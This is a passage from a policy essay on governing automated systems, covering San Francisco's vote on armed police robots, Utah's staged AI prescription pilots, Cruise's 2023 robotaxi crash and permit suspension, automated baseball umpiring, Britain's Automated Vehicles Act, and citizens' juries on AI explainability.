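All three committee members accepted this. Peskin said the police had made the case that lethal force might sometimes be the only option. The police could point to Dallas, where in 2016 officers used a robot carrying explosives to kill a sharpshooter who had killed five policemen. San Francisco owned the same model of robot. But a police spokesperson told Mission Local that the department had no specific plan for using robots this way, and Oakland's police had dropped a similar proposal the month before.

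The full board approved the policy 8–3 on November 29. In *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), Police Chief William Scott called the vote "a testament to the confidence" that the mayor, the board and the people of San Francisco had in his department.

Many San Franciscans disagreed. The following Monday, protesters gathered at City Hall with signs that read "We all saw that movie… No Killer Robots", the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022). About 44 organizations signed a letter of opposition from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Opponents also said the police had not given the public the required 30 days' notice, KQED reported. Hillary Ronen, one of the three supervisors who had voted no, said the board didn't even have "basic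 information to make this decision".

San Francisco's supervisors vote twice on an ordinance, and the second vote is usually a formality. But on December 6, five supervisors changed sides, and the board voted 8–3 to ban lethal force by robots for the time being and send the question back to committee. Mission Local reported that the supervisors passed the rest of the equipment policy unanimously. The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* still contained the ban in 2026.

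### Deliberation or two gut reactions

An officer would have steered the police robots and set off the explosives, so they were not robot deciders. Some opponents seem to have missed this. The signs compared the robots to those in films, and Ronen objected to "a machine on the streets of San Francisco being armed and ready to kill". This part of the protest does look like a gut reaction.

Other opponents understood the machines well. Gordon Mar, one of the five supervisors who switched, said that making state violence "more remote, distanced, & less human" was not a step forward. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had warned that officers using robots have a poorer sense of the situation than they would in person, which makes them more likely to use force wrongly or on the wrong person. These objections are to killing at a distance and would apply equally to any other remote-controlled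 weapon.

The first vote looks more like deference to the police than a gut reaction, since the committee had worked on the policy for several weeks. AB 481 required the supervisors to approve only equipment that had no reasonable alternative, but they accepted a single case from Texas and the department's word that something similar could happen in San Francisco. They could have asked the police to identify any past sieges or shootings in the city that an armed robot would have ended with fewer deaths.

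The supervisors learned little about robots between the two votes. Rafael Mandelman and Matt Dorsey, who opposed the reversal, said that nothing had changed, and they seem to have been right about the safety evidence. The ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco's Killer Robot Debate*, which tells the story from the campaigners' side, suggests that some supervisors had already leaned toward a ban and that the week of protest gave them the support they needed to vote for one.

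The supervisors' second decision, to withhold permission, was still the better one by the law's own standard, because the police had not shown that armed robots were necessary. But under the ban, officers in a siege like the one in Dallas might have to face a danger that a robot could have spared them. The reported debate included no estimate of how likely that was.

The procedure was partly responsible for this outcome. AB 481 required the police to put their rules for robots in writing, and the requirement for two votes gave opponents a week to organize. But San Francisco was unusual. The campaigners report that elected bodies across California, in both conservative and liberal areas, rarely restrict what the police propose unless advocates oppose it. A dangerous clause in a dull proposal might have passed both votes unnoticed.

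### When the reports become routine

Critics expect written justifications to become mere paperwork, and San Francisco's later experience partly supports this view. The police owed the supervisors their first annual report within a year of the policy's approval. In 2024 Supervisor Dean Preston said that it had never arrived, according to 48 Hills' *SF cops haven't disclosed the latest in military gear* (2024). Green hopes that democratic review will restrain agencies, but by then the city's voters had passed a measure that reduced this review, letting the police use many new technologies without the supervisors' approval. State law still required the annual reports.

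The San Francisco Police Department now submits annual reports on its equipment. Its *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026) records that officers used small throwable robots seven times to find suspects, with no injuries, complaints or violations. It lists the robots' annual cost as $1,445, the maintenance estimate from the original policy, although AB 481 requires the total cost, including staff and training. The entry on submachine guns states that officers did not use them in 2024, although the report covers 2025. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors approved the report 11–0 on June 30, 2026 (*Law Enforcement Equipment Use Policy*, 2026).

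A unanimous vote may be reasonable when robots have done so little, but drones, which AB 481 also covers, are a harder test. The department deployed drones about 1,122 times between January and August 2025, or more than four times a day, according to the same annual report. In September 2026, Lipton and Hussain argued for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, in *EFF to San Francisco Police*, that the department's use of drones had outgrown its written policy and evaded local and state oversight. The city's police commission then voted 5–1 for a new drone policy, which still needed the supervisors' approval, according to Solinsky Duryea's *Police commission advances new SFPD drone policy, despite protest* (2026). In November, Bultman found in *Police Drone Data Reveals Lack of Transparency, Privacy Concerns* (2026) that the flight records were vague and had gaps. Officers fly drones every day,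 but this has mostly concerned local reporters and privacy groups, whereas armed robots that had never been used made international news in 2022.

An agency can also keep things out of the report by defining them differently. The San Francisco police left 375 semi-automatic rifles out of their 2022 policy because the chief classed them as "standard-issue service weapons", which AB 481 exempts. An agency could likewise avoid justifying an algorithm by classing it as a spreadsheet.

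Reviewers can make a written justification harder to fake by asking for facts that somebody else can check. Green's experiments would help because an agency would find it much harder to invent 5,200 decisions by its own caseworkers than to copy last year's cost estimate into a form.

### What review costs

Experiments would also give council members more material that they may not be able to judge. A supervisor can see that a policy allows robots to kill, but may not notice that a company tested its program only on easy cases. Canada's peer reviews are one remedy. A council could require a reviewer with no ties to the company to explain the program's main weaknesses in a few plain pages. Council members could then focus on questions that expertise can't settle, such as whether wrongly refusing a benefit is worse than wrongly paying it.

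Review also takes time, and delay can hurt people. Suppose a benefits office handles 10,000 claims a year and its staff wrongly reject 600. A good program would wrongly reject 200, so during a year of review, 400 more people would go without benefits they were entitled to. A bad program would wrongly reject 2,000. Without review, it might run for three years before anyone stopped it; Robodebt lasted longer. In that time it would wrongly reject 4,200 more people than the staff would have.

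If the review always tells good programs from bad ones, it prevents more harm than it causes when the chance that the program is bad is above

400 ÷ (400 + 4,200) ≈ 9 percent.

If the review catches only half of the bad programs, the threshold rises to 16 percent. So a year of review is worthwhile for an untried program from an unknown company, but probably not for one that several similar offices have already used and measured.

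Delay does more harm when software changes quickly. By the time a council approves a program, the company may have replaced it with a better one. Canada's directive tells departments to update their assessments when a system's functions or scope change, but a full review of every new version would leave agencies always using outdated software. Canada and Green both limit this problem by reserving the strictest requirements for high-stakes decisions.

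The procedure is also one-sided, because the staff in the example can go on wrongly rejecting 600 people a year without a report or a vote. Green points out that an agency that turns down an algorithm can still improve its decisions in other ways, but the procedure doesn't require it to.

The experiments could correct part of this imbalance. To show that a program improves the staff's decisions, the agency has to measure how well they decide without it, and most agencies lack this human baseline. If the agency had to publish the baseline whatever the council decided, a council that rejected the program would know how many mistakes the staff were likely to keep making.

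## Handing over control in stages

An agency can test a program on old case files before adopting it, but the files won't show whether patients describe their symptoms accurately to a chatbot, or what a robotaxi does when a fire engine comes up behind it. Only real use provides that evidence, but a cautious government won't allow real use until it has some. To get around this, the government can use staged permission, giving the machine a little control, watching it closely, and granting more as it passes set tests. Drug regulators have long worked this way, letting companies try a new medicine on a few dozen volunteers before giving it to thousands.

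A complete scheme has six parts. The first task is narrow, so that mistakes do limited damage, and people supervise it closely. The government decides in advance what it will measure, what result will let it loosen supervision, and what will make it tighten supervision again. It also sets a date when the permission ends unless someone renews it. Leaving out a part weakens the others. For example, if the government doesn't decide what result is good enough, supervision may loosen simply because time has passed.

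Handing over control in stages also eases Woods's dilemma about machines that are still worse than people but would improve with use. A small, supervised trial gives the machine some practice while exposing few people to its mistakes.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it run a regulatory sandbox, a program that temporarily waives particular rules for one company while the government monitors it. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot answers health questions, and the service opened in January 2026.

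Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets Doctronic's software renew a patient's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Patients prove their identity, photograph the label or bottle, and answer questions about side effects, allergies and other medicines. The software may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and it must refer complicated cases to a doctor. For the first 250 patients, a doctor approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the software sends renewals itself and doctors review every one afterward. Doctors then review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. The agreement lasts 12 months, with a possible extension, and the state can end it at any time.

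The agreement listed things to measure, such as how often doctors agreed with the software, but set no thresholds for them. A later agreement with Legion Health, whose software renews some psychiatric medicines, did set thresholds. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors must agree with more than 98 percent of the software's first 250 renewals and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000.

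Doctronic's first stage also tested too few prescriptions for the number of drugs it covered. The original list had 192 entries, so 250 patients renewing one prescription each would have provided an average of 1.3 tests per entry. The state has since fixed much of this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that each group of medicines must now reach 250 prescriptions before it can advance. The office also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, a treatment for irregular heartbeats that can itself cause dangerous ones.

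The state's Medical Licensing Board, which advises on the regulation of doctors, learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinical judgment, and that patients whose refills are approved without that judgment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had vetted the plan and that doctors were still approving every renewal. They added that the board had sidestepped the intent of the state's open-meetings law by writing a letter outside a public meeting. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the answer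 had essentially been, "no, you don’t have a say in it".

The officials were right that close supervision limited the danger at that point. But the plan already provided for looser supervision later, and the board had not helped design it. The office has since set up a working group with the board, which now comments on new proposals.

The two sides also compared the software with different things. The board had in mind a doctor who reassesses the patient, while Doctronic's proposal claims that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contact with the patient. The agreement's main safety measures compare the software with the doctors who review it, not with ordinary renewals. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), officials did look at ordinary practice when considering whether Doctronic should need access to patients' health records.

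### What the renewals have shown

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. In 97 percent of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate.

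The 97 percent figure is biased in the software's favor, because the second doctor saw only the cases the first had questioned. A second doctor might also have objected to some of the approved renewals. The figures also imply that second doctors rejected about two-thirds of the first doctors' objections. If doctors disagree that often, their agreement with the software is only a rough guide to whether it is right.

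Doctors thought the software had been too cautious in 31 percent of the cases it declined to renew. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Such a change could help patients, but the doctors would not have checked the new version, so its count toward the next stage should start again.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has begun an independent review. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Outside testers who tried to misuse the software had found weaknesses, and the office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot was helping anyone.

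Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first stage. The state deserves credit for not advancing the software on a timetable. But the agreement was due to end in October 2026, which left less than three months for the software to send renewals on its own. The state would have to extend the pilot to learn much about the later stages.

### New prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah let software from another company, Nolla Health, start treatments as well as renew them. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that adults with mild or moderate acne can get a prescription without seeing a doctor, for a fee starting at $4.99 a month. The software examines photographs of the patient's face and their answers to questions, then chooses from a short list of creams and gels. It can't prescribe pills, and it must turn away or refer anyone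 who is pregnant or has severe acne.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot with three stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them daily. Doctors then check a sample each week until the pilot ends on October 5, 2027.

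The state's account is stricter in places. According to its answers to common questions, two independent doctors must approve each prescription in the first stage. To advance, the software must match the doctors' judgment at least 95 percent of the time "across hundreds of cases" without missing any hard stops (rules that block a prescription outright, such as the one for pregnancy). A first stage of 100 patients seems too small to supply hundreds of cases. For the last stage, the state's account lists monthly audits of at least 10 percent of prescriptions instead of weekly samples. Patients should be able to find out which version applies to them.

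The rule for returning control to doctors is clear. The company must report any severe adverse event within 24 hours. The software can then no longer prescribe alone, and doctors go back to approving every prescription.

The 95 percent threshold may not be very demanding. Nolla says clinicians already agreed with more than 96 percent of the software's recommendations before the pilot. Nobody can say whether 95 percent is good without knowing how often two dermatologists agree with each other. Software below the threshold could also pass by luck. If the test used 100 cases, software that doctors would agree with only 93 percent of the time in the long run would pass about three times in ten.

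The doctors overseeing the pilot may not be fully independent of Nolla, because the company's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, is one of them. Utah can also waive only its own rules. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the software might count as a medical device under federal law, in which case it could need approval from the Food and Drug Administration.

### Rare harms in small trials

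If none of the first 500 patients suffered serious harm, we could be 95 percent confident only that the true rate was below 3 ÷ 500, or about 1 in 170. The same rule limits what a fleet's record can show about deaths. The table shows the chance that a trial of a given size would include at least one case of serious harm. The last column uses the combined size of Doctronic's first two stages.

| True rate of serious harm | 100 patients | 500 patients | 1,250 patients |
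|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 71% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 12% |

A common harm will show up among 500 patients, but one that affects 1 patient in 1,000 usually won't. These figures hold only if someone notices the harm. A doctor who looks at the same photographs as the software can spot a poor choice of cream, but not an allergic reaction a week later or a skin cancer that both doctor and software mistook for a pimple.

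This may be acceptable for acne creams, because serious reactions are rare and most side effects go away when the patient stops using the cream. The same numbers are less reassuring for Doctronic, whose list includes blood thinners that can cause fatal bleeding in patients who shouldn't take them.

Checking a sample of prescriptions in the last stage would probably miss rare harms. If Nolla treated 20,000 patients and seriously harmed 1 in 10,000, we would expect two cases. A doctor who checked a random tenth of the prescriptions would have an 81 percent chance of missing both. Reports from patients, pharmacists and emergency rooms would be much more likely to reveal such cases, so the state should make sure those reports reach someone who can stop the software.

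### California's permits

California has issued permits for automated cars in stages for more than a decade. Its Department of Motor Vehicles has one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without a driver, and a third for public use. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides separately whether a company may carry passengers and charge them.

Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, moved through these steps quickly. In June 2022 the commission let it charge for driverless rides at night in part of San Francisco. On August 10, 2023, the commission voted 3–1 to let both Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. City officials had objected that the cars kept getting in the way of firefighters. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire truck that was on its way to an emergency, and the DMV had Cruise cut its fleet in half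 while the agency investigated.

On the night of October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The human driver fled. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped on top of her. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Engineers Cruise later hired concluded that an attentive human driver would have realized there had been a collision and would not have driven on without checking.

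Cruise met with DMV officials the next day. The DMV says that the company showed it video only up to the first stop and didn't mention the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and got the full video on October 13. In January 2024, lawyers hired by Cruise and General Motors reported that Cruise had tried to play the whole video for regulators, but that a poor internet connection interfered in some meetings. They found that employees who knew about the dragging had chosen to rely on the video instead of describing what happened. The lawyers blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and didn't find that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators.

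On October 24 the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits. It found that the cars weren't safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled 950 cars to fix their software. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff in December. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay federal road safety regulators $1.5 million, and admitted in a separate criminal case that it had filed a false report with them. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

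### Panic or a working trigger

The suspension looks more like a working trigger than a panicked reaction. The DMV acted three weeks after the crash and 11 days after it received the full video, which was long enough to check the facts. It cited grounds already in its regulations and told Cruise how to apply for reinstatement. It also let Cruise keep its permit for testing with safety drivers, so the company returned to an earlier stage and could have advanced again.

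The DMV left Waymo's permits alone, which suggests it was not acting on a general alarm about robotaxis. This is only modest evidence, since Arizona also singled out Uber after the company's fatal crash in 2018, in the decision that Woods criticizes. Waymo's later expansion is stronger evidence. One of its cars hit a cyclist in San Francisco in February 2024, causing minor injuries, and the DMV looked into it. A few weeks later, the Public Utilities Commission still let Waymo expand into Los Angeles and down the San Francisco Peninsula. Regulators had reason to treat Waymo differently, because its crash rate was low and they had not caught it hiding a crash.

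The DMV never compared Cruise's crashes with those of human drivers, and Woods might object to that, especially as a human driver had caused this crash. The comparison would matter if the DMV had been deciding whether robotaxis were safe enough in general. But a permit system depends on what companies report, and once regulators can't trust a company's account of its worst crash, they can't trust the rest of its record either. The fault was also in software that every Cruise car used, whereas taking one bad driver off the road does nothing about other bad drivers.

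The system worked less well before October. The DMV and the commission relied on broad judgments about safety, with no published crash rate that Cruise or the city could have used to determine when the company could advance. The commission approved the biggest expansion while the fire department was still complaining, and within days the DMV had to reverse part of it.

Draft rules the DMV published in 2025 would have added a requirement of 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for ordinary cars. That is enough to reveal frequent faults, but human drivers average only about 0.2 police-reportable crashes over that distance, so a company could complete a stage without a crash even if its cars were much more dangerous than human drivers.

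### Automated balls and strikes

Major League Baseball also tested automated calls in stages and directly compared two degrees of control. When a batter doesn't swing, the home plate umpire judges whether the ball passed through the strike zone, an area above the plate that runs roughly from the batter's knees to the middle of the body. Cameras can now measure the ball's location to within a fraction of an inch. Human umpires get about 94 percent of these calls right, according to the website UmpScorecards.

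Major League Baseball first tried automated ball and strike calls in 2019 in the Atlantic League, an independent league that had agreed to test new rules. It then brought the system to its own lower minor leagues and, by 2023, to every Triple-A ballpark, one level below the majors. For part of each week, software called every pitch and the umpire only announced the result. In the other games, the umpire made the calls, but the batter, pitcher or catcher could challenge a call and have the software decide.

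Both team staff and fans preferred the challenge system. In the league's Triple-A polling, 61 percent of team staff liked it best, 28 percent wanted human umpires alone, and 11 percent wanted full automation. Among fans the figures were 47, 30 and 23 percent. The league dropped full automation in Triple-A in June 2024 and tried challenges in major league spring training in 2025. Teams made about four challenges a game and won 52 percent of them, and each took about 14 seconds. In September 2025 a committee of owners, players and an umpire approved the challenge system for the 2026 season. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps any that it wins.

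The challenge system leaves most mistakes in place. An umpire calls roughly 150 pitches a game, so an accuracy of 94 percent means about nine wrong calls. At the spring training rate, challenges correct about two of them, which raises accuracy to about 95 percent. Players probably save their challenges for the calls that matter most, so the benefit is larger than this suggests, but full automation would still be more accurate.

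Many of the people who preferred challenges had seen both systems at work and wanted something besides accuracy, although their preference looks like algorithm aversion in the strict sense. Some catchers, for example, are skilled at framing, or catching a borderline pitch so that the umpire calls it a strike. Full automation makes framing worthless. Whether that removes a trick or a skill depends on what baseball is for, and the trial gave the league time to find out what players and fans thought.

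Challenges also let a person make the decision and have a machine review it only when someone affected asks, which reverses the usual arrangement of a human checking a machine. Courts could do this by letting defendants whom a judge has jailed request a program's risk estimate. A low score would lead to a second hearing. Because only jailed defendants could request an estimate, the program couldn't jail anyone the judge had released.

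Baseball was an unusually easy place to test automated calls, though. Cameras show the right call within seconds, every game has more than a hundred test cases, and a wrong call injures nobody. A bail court may wait months to learn whether a defendant returns, and it never learns what the people it jailed would have done if released. The league could also reasonably go by people's preferences, because the game exists to entertain. A preference for human judges is a much weaker reason to accept mistakes when they put people in jail.

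### Consent to public trials

Staged permission turns the public into test subjects. Medical researchers generally have to get informed consent from the people they experiment on, and Utah's patients do agree to take part. But the Doctronic agreement requires disclosures about the use of AI, the handling of personal data and how to complain, not about how often doctors have disagreed with the software or whether a doctor will see the renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Patients would need both of those facts to judge the risk. Someone who can't afford a doctor's visit may also feel they have little choice.

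The woman whom the Cruise car dragged hadn't agreed to be part of a trial, and no company could ask every pedestrian in San Francisco. Cities already expose pedestrians to new human drivers without their consent, so consent can't be an absolute requirement for using the streets. But unlike a novice driver, a company tests its cars for profit. When individual consent is impossible, the government should at least have a public body approve the trial, keep the added risk small, and make the company pay for any injuries. California met most of these conditions, but San Francisco's officials had no vote, even though the trial was on their streets.

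### Early results and pressure to continue

The first stages may also be a poor guide to the later ones. People who sign up for an acne app in its first month are probably more comfortable with technology than those who join later, and doctors who know that the state is watching may review more carefully than they will a year later. Cruise's first paid rides were at night, when fewer people were in the street. Utah handles this problem well by requiring each group of medicines to pass separately, so the test is repeated when the task widens. A city could also require a new test when a robotaxi company moves from dry streets to snowy ones.

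The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects that human review in Utah becomes "episodic rather than continuous" as the stages advance. The stages are meant to reduce human review, and the evidence on human oversight gives little reason to think that doctors would stay alert while approving thousands of routine renewals. The objection is stronger if the evidence doesn't justify each move to the next stage. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) mentions an analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* that found real guardrails in Utah's approach but limited evidence before deployment.

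Pilots can also be hard to stop. Utah's agreement with Doctronic specifies that the state doesn't endorse the product, but the state announced the agreement in a press release titled *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. Officials who have called a partnership groundbreaking will find it awkward to cancel. Patients also come to depend on the service, and Doctronic describes repeat use as "off the charts". Utah approved three more health pilots in October 2026 despite the controversy over the first (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). None of this proves that the state has lost its objectivity, since a regulator with good results would also expand the program, but the office that negotiates the agreements also judges how they are going.

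An end date helps only if it comes soon enough and the permission lapses. Utah's pilots stop after 12 months unless the office extends them. A bill Senator Ted Cruz introduced in 2025 would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. By then, a company could have so many customers that regulators would be unwilling to let the waiver expire.

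Governments can reduce the pressure by letting people who didn't set up the pilot decide whether to renew it, and by announcing in advance which results would end it. Utah has taken a step in this direction by bringing in outside auditors to check companies' claims. Baseball's experience suggests that a long trial doesn't have to end in full automation. The league spent five years developing software that could call every pitch, but still gave most of the calls back to the umpires.

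## Expert commissions and citizens' juries

A pilot can show how often a robotaxi crashes or a chatbot picks the wrong cream, but it takes a general law to settle who is responsible for a crash and how safe a machine must be before it can be used. Before writing such a law, some governments ask people outside politics to consider these questions. They may appoint experts, who often take years, or invite ordinary citizens, who usually take days.

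### Britain's review of automated vehicles

In 2018 the British government asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, two independent bodies that recommend changes to the law, to review the rules for self-driving vehicles. The commissions consulted the public on safety and legal responsibility in 2018, on passenger services such as robotaxis in 2019, and on a complete system of regulation in 2020. They received about 400 written responses. Their joint report, published on January 26, 2022, made 75 recommendations, according to *Automated vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon.

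The main difficulty was that traffic law assumes a driver. Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway with a woman in the driving seat, and it enters a lane closed by a red sign. Under the commissions' plan, she would have committed no offence. The company that submitted the car for approval, which the commissions called the authorised self-driving entity, would answer to a regulator that could fine it, order changes or withdraw the approval.

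As the "user-in-charge", the woman would still have to insure the car, be fit to drive it, and take over if it gave her a clear and timely warning. If she ignored the warning, the car would have to limit the danger, for example by stopping, but she would lose her legal protection. A robotaxi has no user-in-charge, so a licensed operator would handle its maintenance, insurance and remote support. Anyone the car injured could claim from its insurer under a 2018 Act of Parliament, and the insurer could then pursue the manufacturer.

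The commissions also wanted to make it a crime for these companies to withhold or misstate safety information, with heavier penalties if someone died or was seriously injured. Senior managers could be liable too. In California, by comparison, Cruise lost its driverless permits and paid the Public Utilities Commission a $112,500 penalty for withholding information about its 2023 crash.

Perhaps the commissions' best decision was to distinguish sharply between features that assist a driver and features that drive, and to count a car as self-driving only if it was safe without anyone monitoring it. They knew that people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely needs their help. Under the British plan, a car that needs monitoring would remain an ordinary car, and the person monitoring it would remain its driver and bear all the blame.

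### A careful and competent driver

In their third consultation, the commissions offered three possible standards for how safe a self-driving car must be: as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, or safer than the average human driver. Their final report left the choice to ministers, because the amount of risk a country will accept is a political question, and advised them to include a comparison with the harm that human drivers cause.

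The government introduced its bill in November 2023 with the mildest kind of standard, that British roads should become safer overall. Parliament made the standard stricter, which Brian Wong, a lawyer quoted in Van Fleet World's *Self-driving vehicles to be on British roads by 2026*, considered the main change to the bill. The Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and the roads safer than they would be without these cars.

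The difference matters because a few bad drivers raise the average a lot. If careful drivers cover 90 percent of a country's miles and have 1 injury crash per million miles, while drunk, tired and reckless drivers cover the rest and have 11, the average is 2. A self-driving car with 1.5 injury crashes per million miles would be 25 percent safer than the average driver but 50 percent more dangerous than a careful one. It would prevent one crash in four if it replaced a typical mix of drivers, but crashes would rise if only careful drivers bought it.

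Under the Act's first aim, the government should keep this car off the road, even where it would save lives by replacing a typical mix of drivers. Woods would allow the car in those cases, and would be right if only the number of lives saved mattered. The opposing argument is that the law never excuses a human driver for being better than average. A motorist who carelessly hits a cyclist can't plead that drunk drivers do worse, and the cyclist could fairly ask why a company should be able to.

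The standard is also hard to measure. It resembles the British test for careless driving, in which a court asks how a competent and careful driver would have handled a particular maneuver. Nobody keeps crash statistics for careful and competent drivers, so a regulator will have to estimate their crash rate by removing drunk and reckless drivers from the general figures, judge how a car behaves in particular situations, or do both. Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament that the government had asked for evidence the year before on how it could use, describe and measure the principles. The government put a draft out for comment on June 17, 2026. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) invited replies from anyone, with or without technical expertise, since the principles will determine which cars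 may use public roads.

### From the Act to the street

When the Act passed, the government expected self-driving vehicles on the roads by 2026. By late 2026 only parts of the Act were in force. The rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on May 15, 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*, 2026). The government plans to implement the whole Act in 2027 (UK government, *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*), nine years after the commissions began.

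In early September, no company was using the new driverless permits. London's first robotaxi service, which runs cars from the British company Wayve through Uber, had a human in the driving seat. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explained that the cars were licensed as private hire vehicles, the British category for minicabs, which legally require a driver. London therefore had, under an old licensing law, roughly the arrangement that the Minneapolis council had failed to impose.

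The Act also requires services that resemble taxis to have the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is the mayor's transport agency. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) considers what that consent should depend on. Its criteria include road danger, congestion, accessibility, passengers' safety and the needs of the emergency services, and one chapter covers job losses and a fair transition for taxi and minicab drivers.

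The Law Commissions had said little about drivers' jobs, because the government had asked them about safety and legal responsibility. Within that remit they worked deliberately in the sense used here, stating the goal, publishing the alternatives, inviting objections and giving reasons for each choice. Parliament kept nearly all of their structure. London's politicians will have to answer the question of drivers' jobs, which dominated the debate in Minneapolis, without much help from the commissions.

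### Germany's ethics commission and America's lost office

In 2016 Germany's transport minister asked experts directly about values by appointing an ethics commission under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Constitutional Court. In June 2017 the commission published 20 rules for automated driving. One rule lets a government license automated systems only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which the commission called a "positive balance of risks". This standard is close to Woods's comparative standard and milder than the British one, and the car with 1.5 injury crashes per million miles could meet it.

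Other rules apply even when breaking them would reduce the total harm. If a crash is unavoidable, the software may not select victims by age, sex or disability. It also may not sacrifice one person to save others, although engineers may program cars with the general aim of injuring as few people as possible. The ban on sacrificing people follows the same principle as the court's 2006 ruling on hijacked planes.

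The commission reported too late to shape Germany's first law on automated driving, which parliament had passed that spring. But its rule that software must not weigh lives by personal characteristics became binding through a 2021 law that allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas. It is less clear whether 14 appointed people had any special right to make that rule. An equally expert panel with a different philosopher or one more engineer might have written a different one.

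From 1974 to 1995, the United States had a permanent body for this kind of work, the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote about 750 studies for Congress. Its board had equal numbers from both parties, and its studies generally set out options and their likely effects without recommending one. Critics complained that the studies took too long and duplicated work done elsewhere. A new Republican majority ended the office's funding, saving about $20 million a year. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has since taken on some technology assessment.

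A policy Delphi is a cheaper way for governments to consult experts. Specialists answer a questionnaire, consider one another's answers, and then answer again. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes one with 29 European AI experts, including five policymakers, who completed two rounds in mid-2024. The organizers used the first round to find out where the experts disagreed most, for example over the role of citizens in governing AI. A legislator may learn more from a clear list of disagreements than from a consensus reached by leaving out the hard questions.

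### How a citizens' jury works

A citizens' jury is a small group, chosen to reflect the public, that hears evidence, discusses it and reports a judgment. The Jefferson Center, an American nonprofit, developed the method in the 1970s. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two English juries held in February 2019, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. The jurors considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that made the decisions less accurate.

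The organizers advertised mainly on a job website, and 451 people applied. They chose 18 for each city, matching the English population as well as they could in age, sex, ethnicity, education and employment. They also matched the jurors' comfort with automated decisions to the results of a national survey, so that neither enthusiasts nor skeptics would be overrepresented. They interviewed candidates by telephone to exclude anyone with expertise or a stake in the answer. Each juror received £500 for five days, plus £25 for expenses.

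Expert witnesses, some arguing for a position and others giving a neutral account, spoke to the jurors and took questions. Three outsiders checked the materials in advance for bias toward either answer, and the researchers who analyzed the jurors' reasons had no part in running the juries. On the third and fourth days, the jurors discussed four uses of AI in small groups, then voted by secret electronic ballot. For each use, they could choose a system that gave a full explanation but was less accurate than a human expert, one that gave a partial explanation and was as accurate as the expert, or one that gave no explanation but was more accurate.

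| Use of AI | Least accurate, full explanation | As accurate as an expert, partial explanation | Most accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Screening job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

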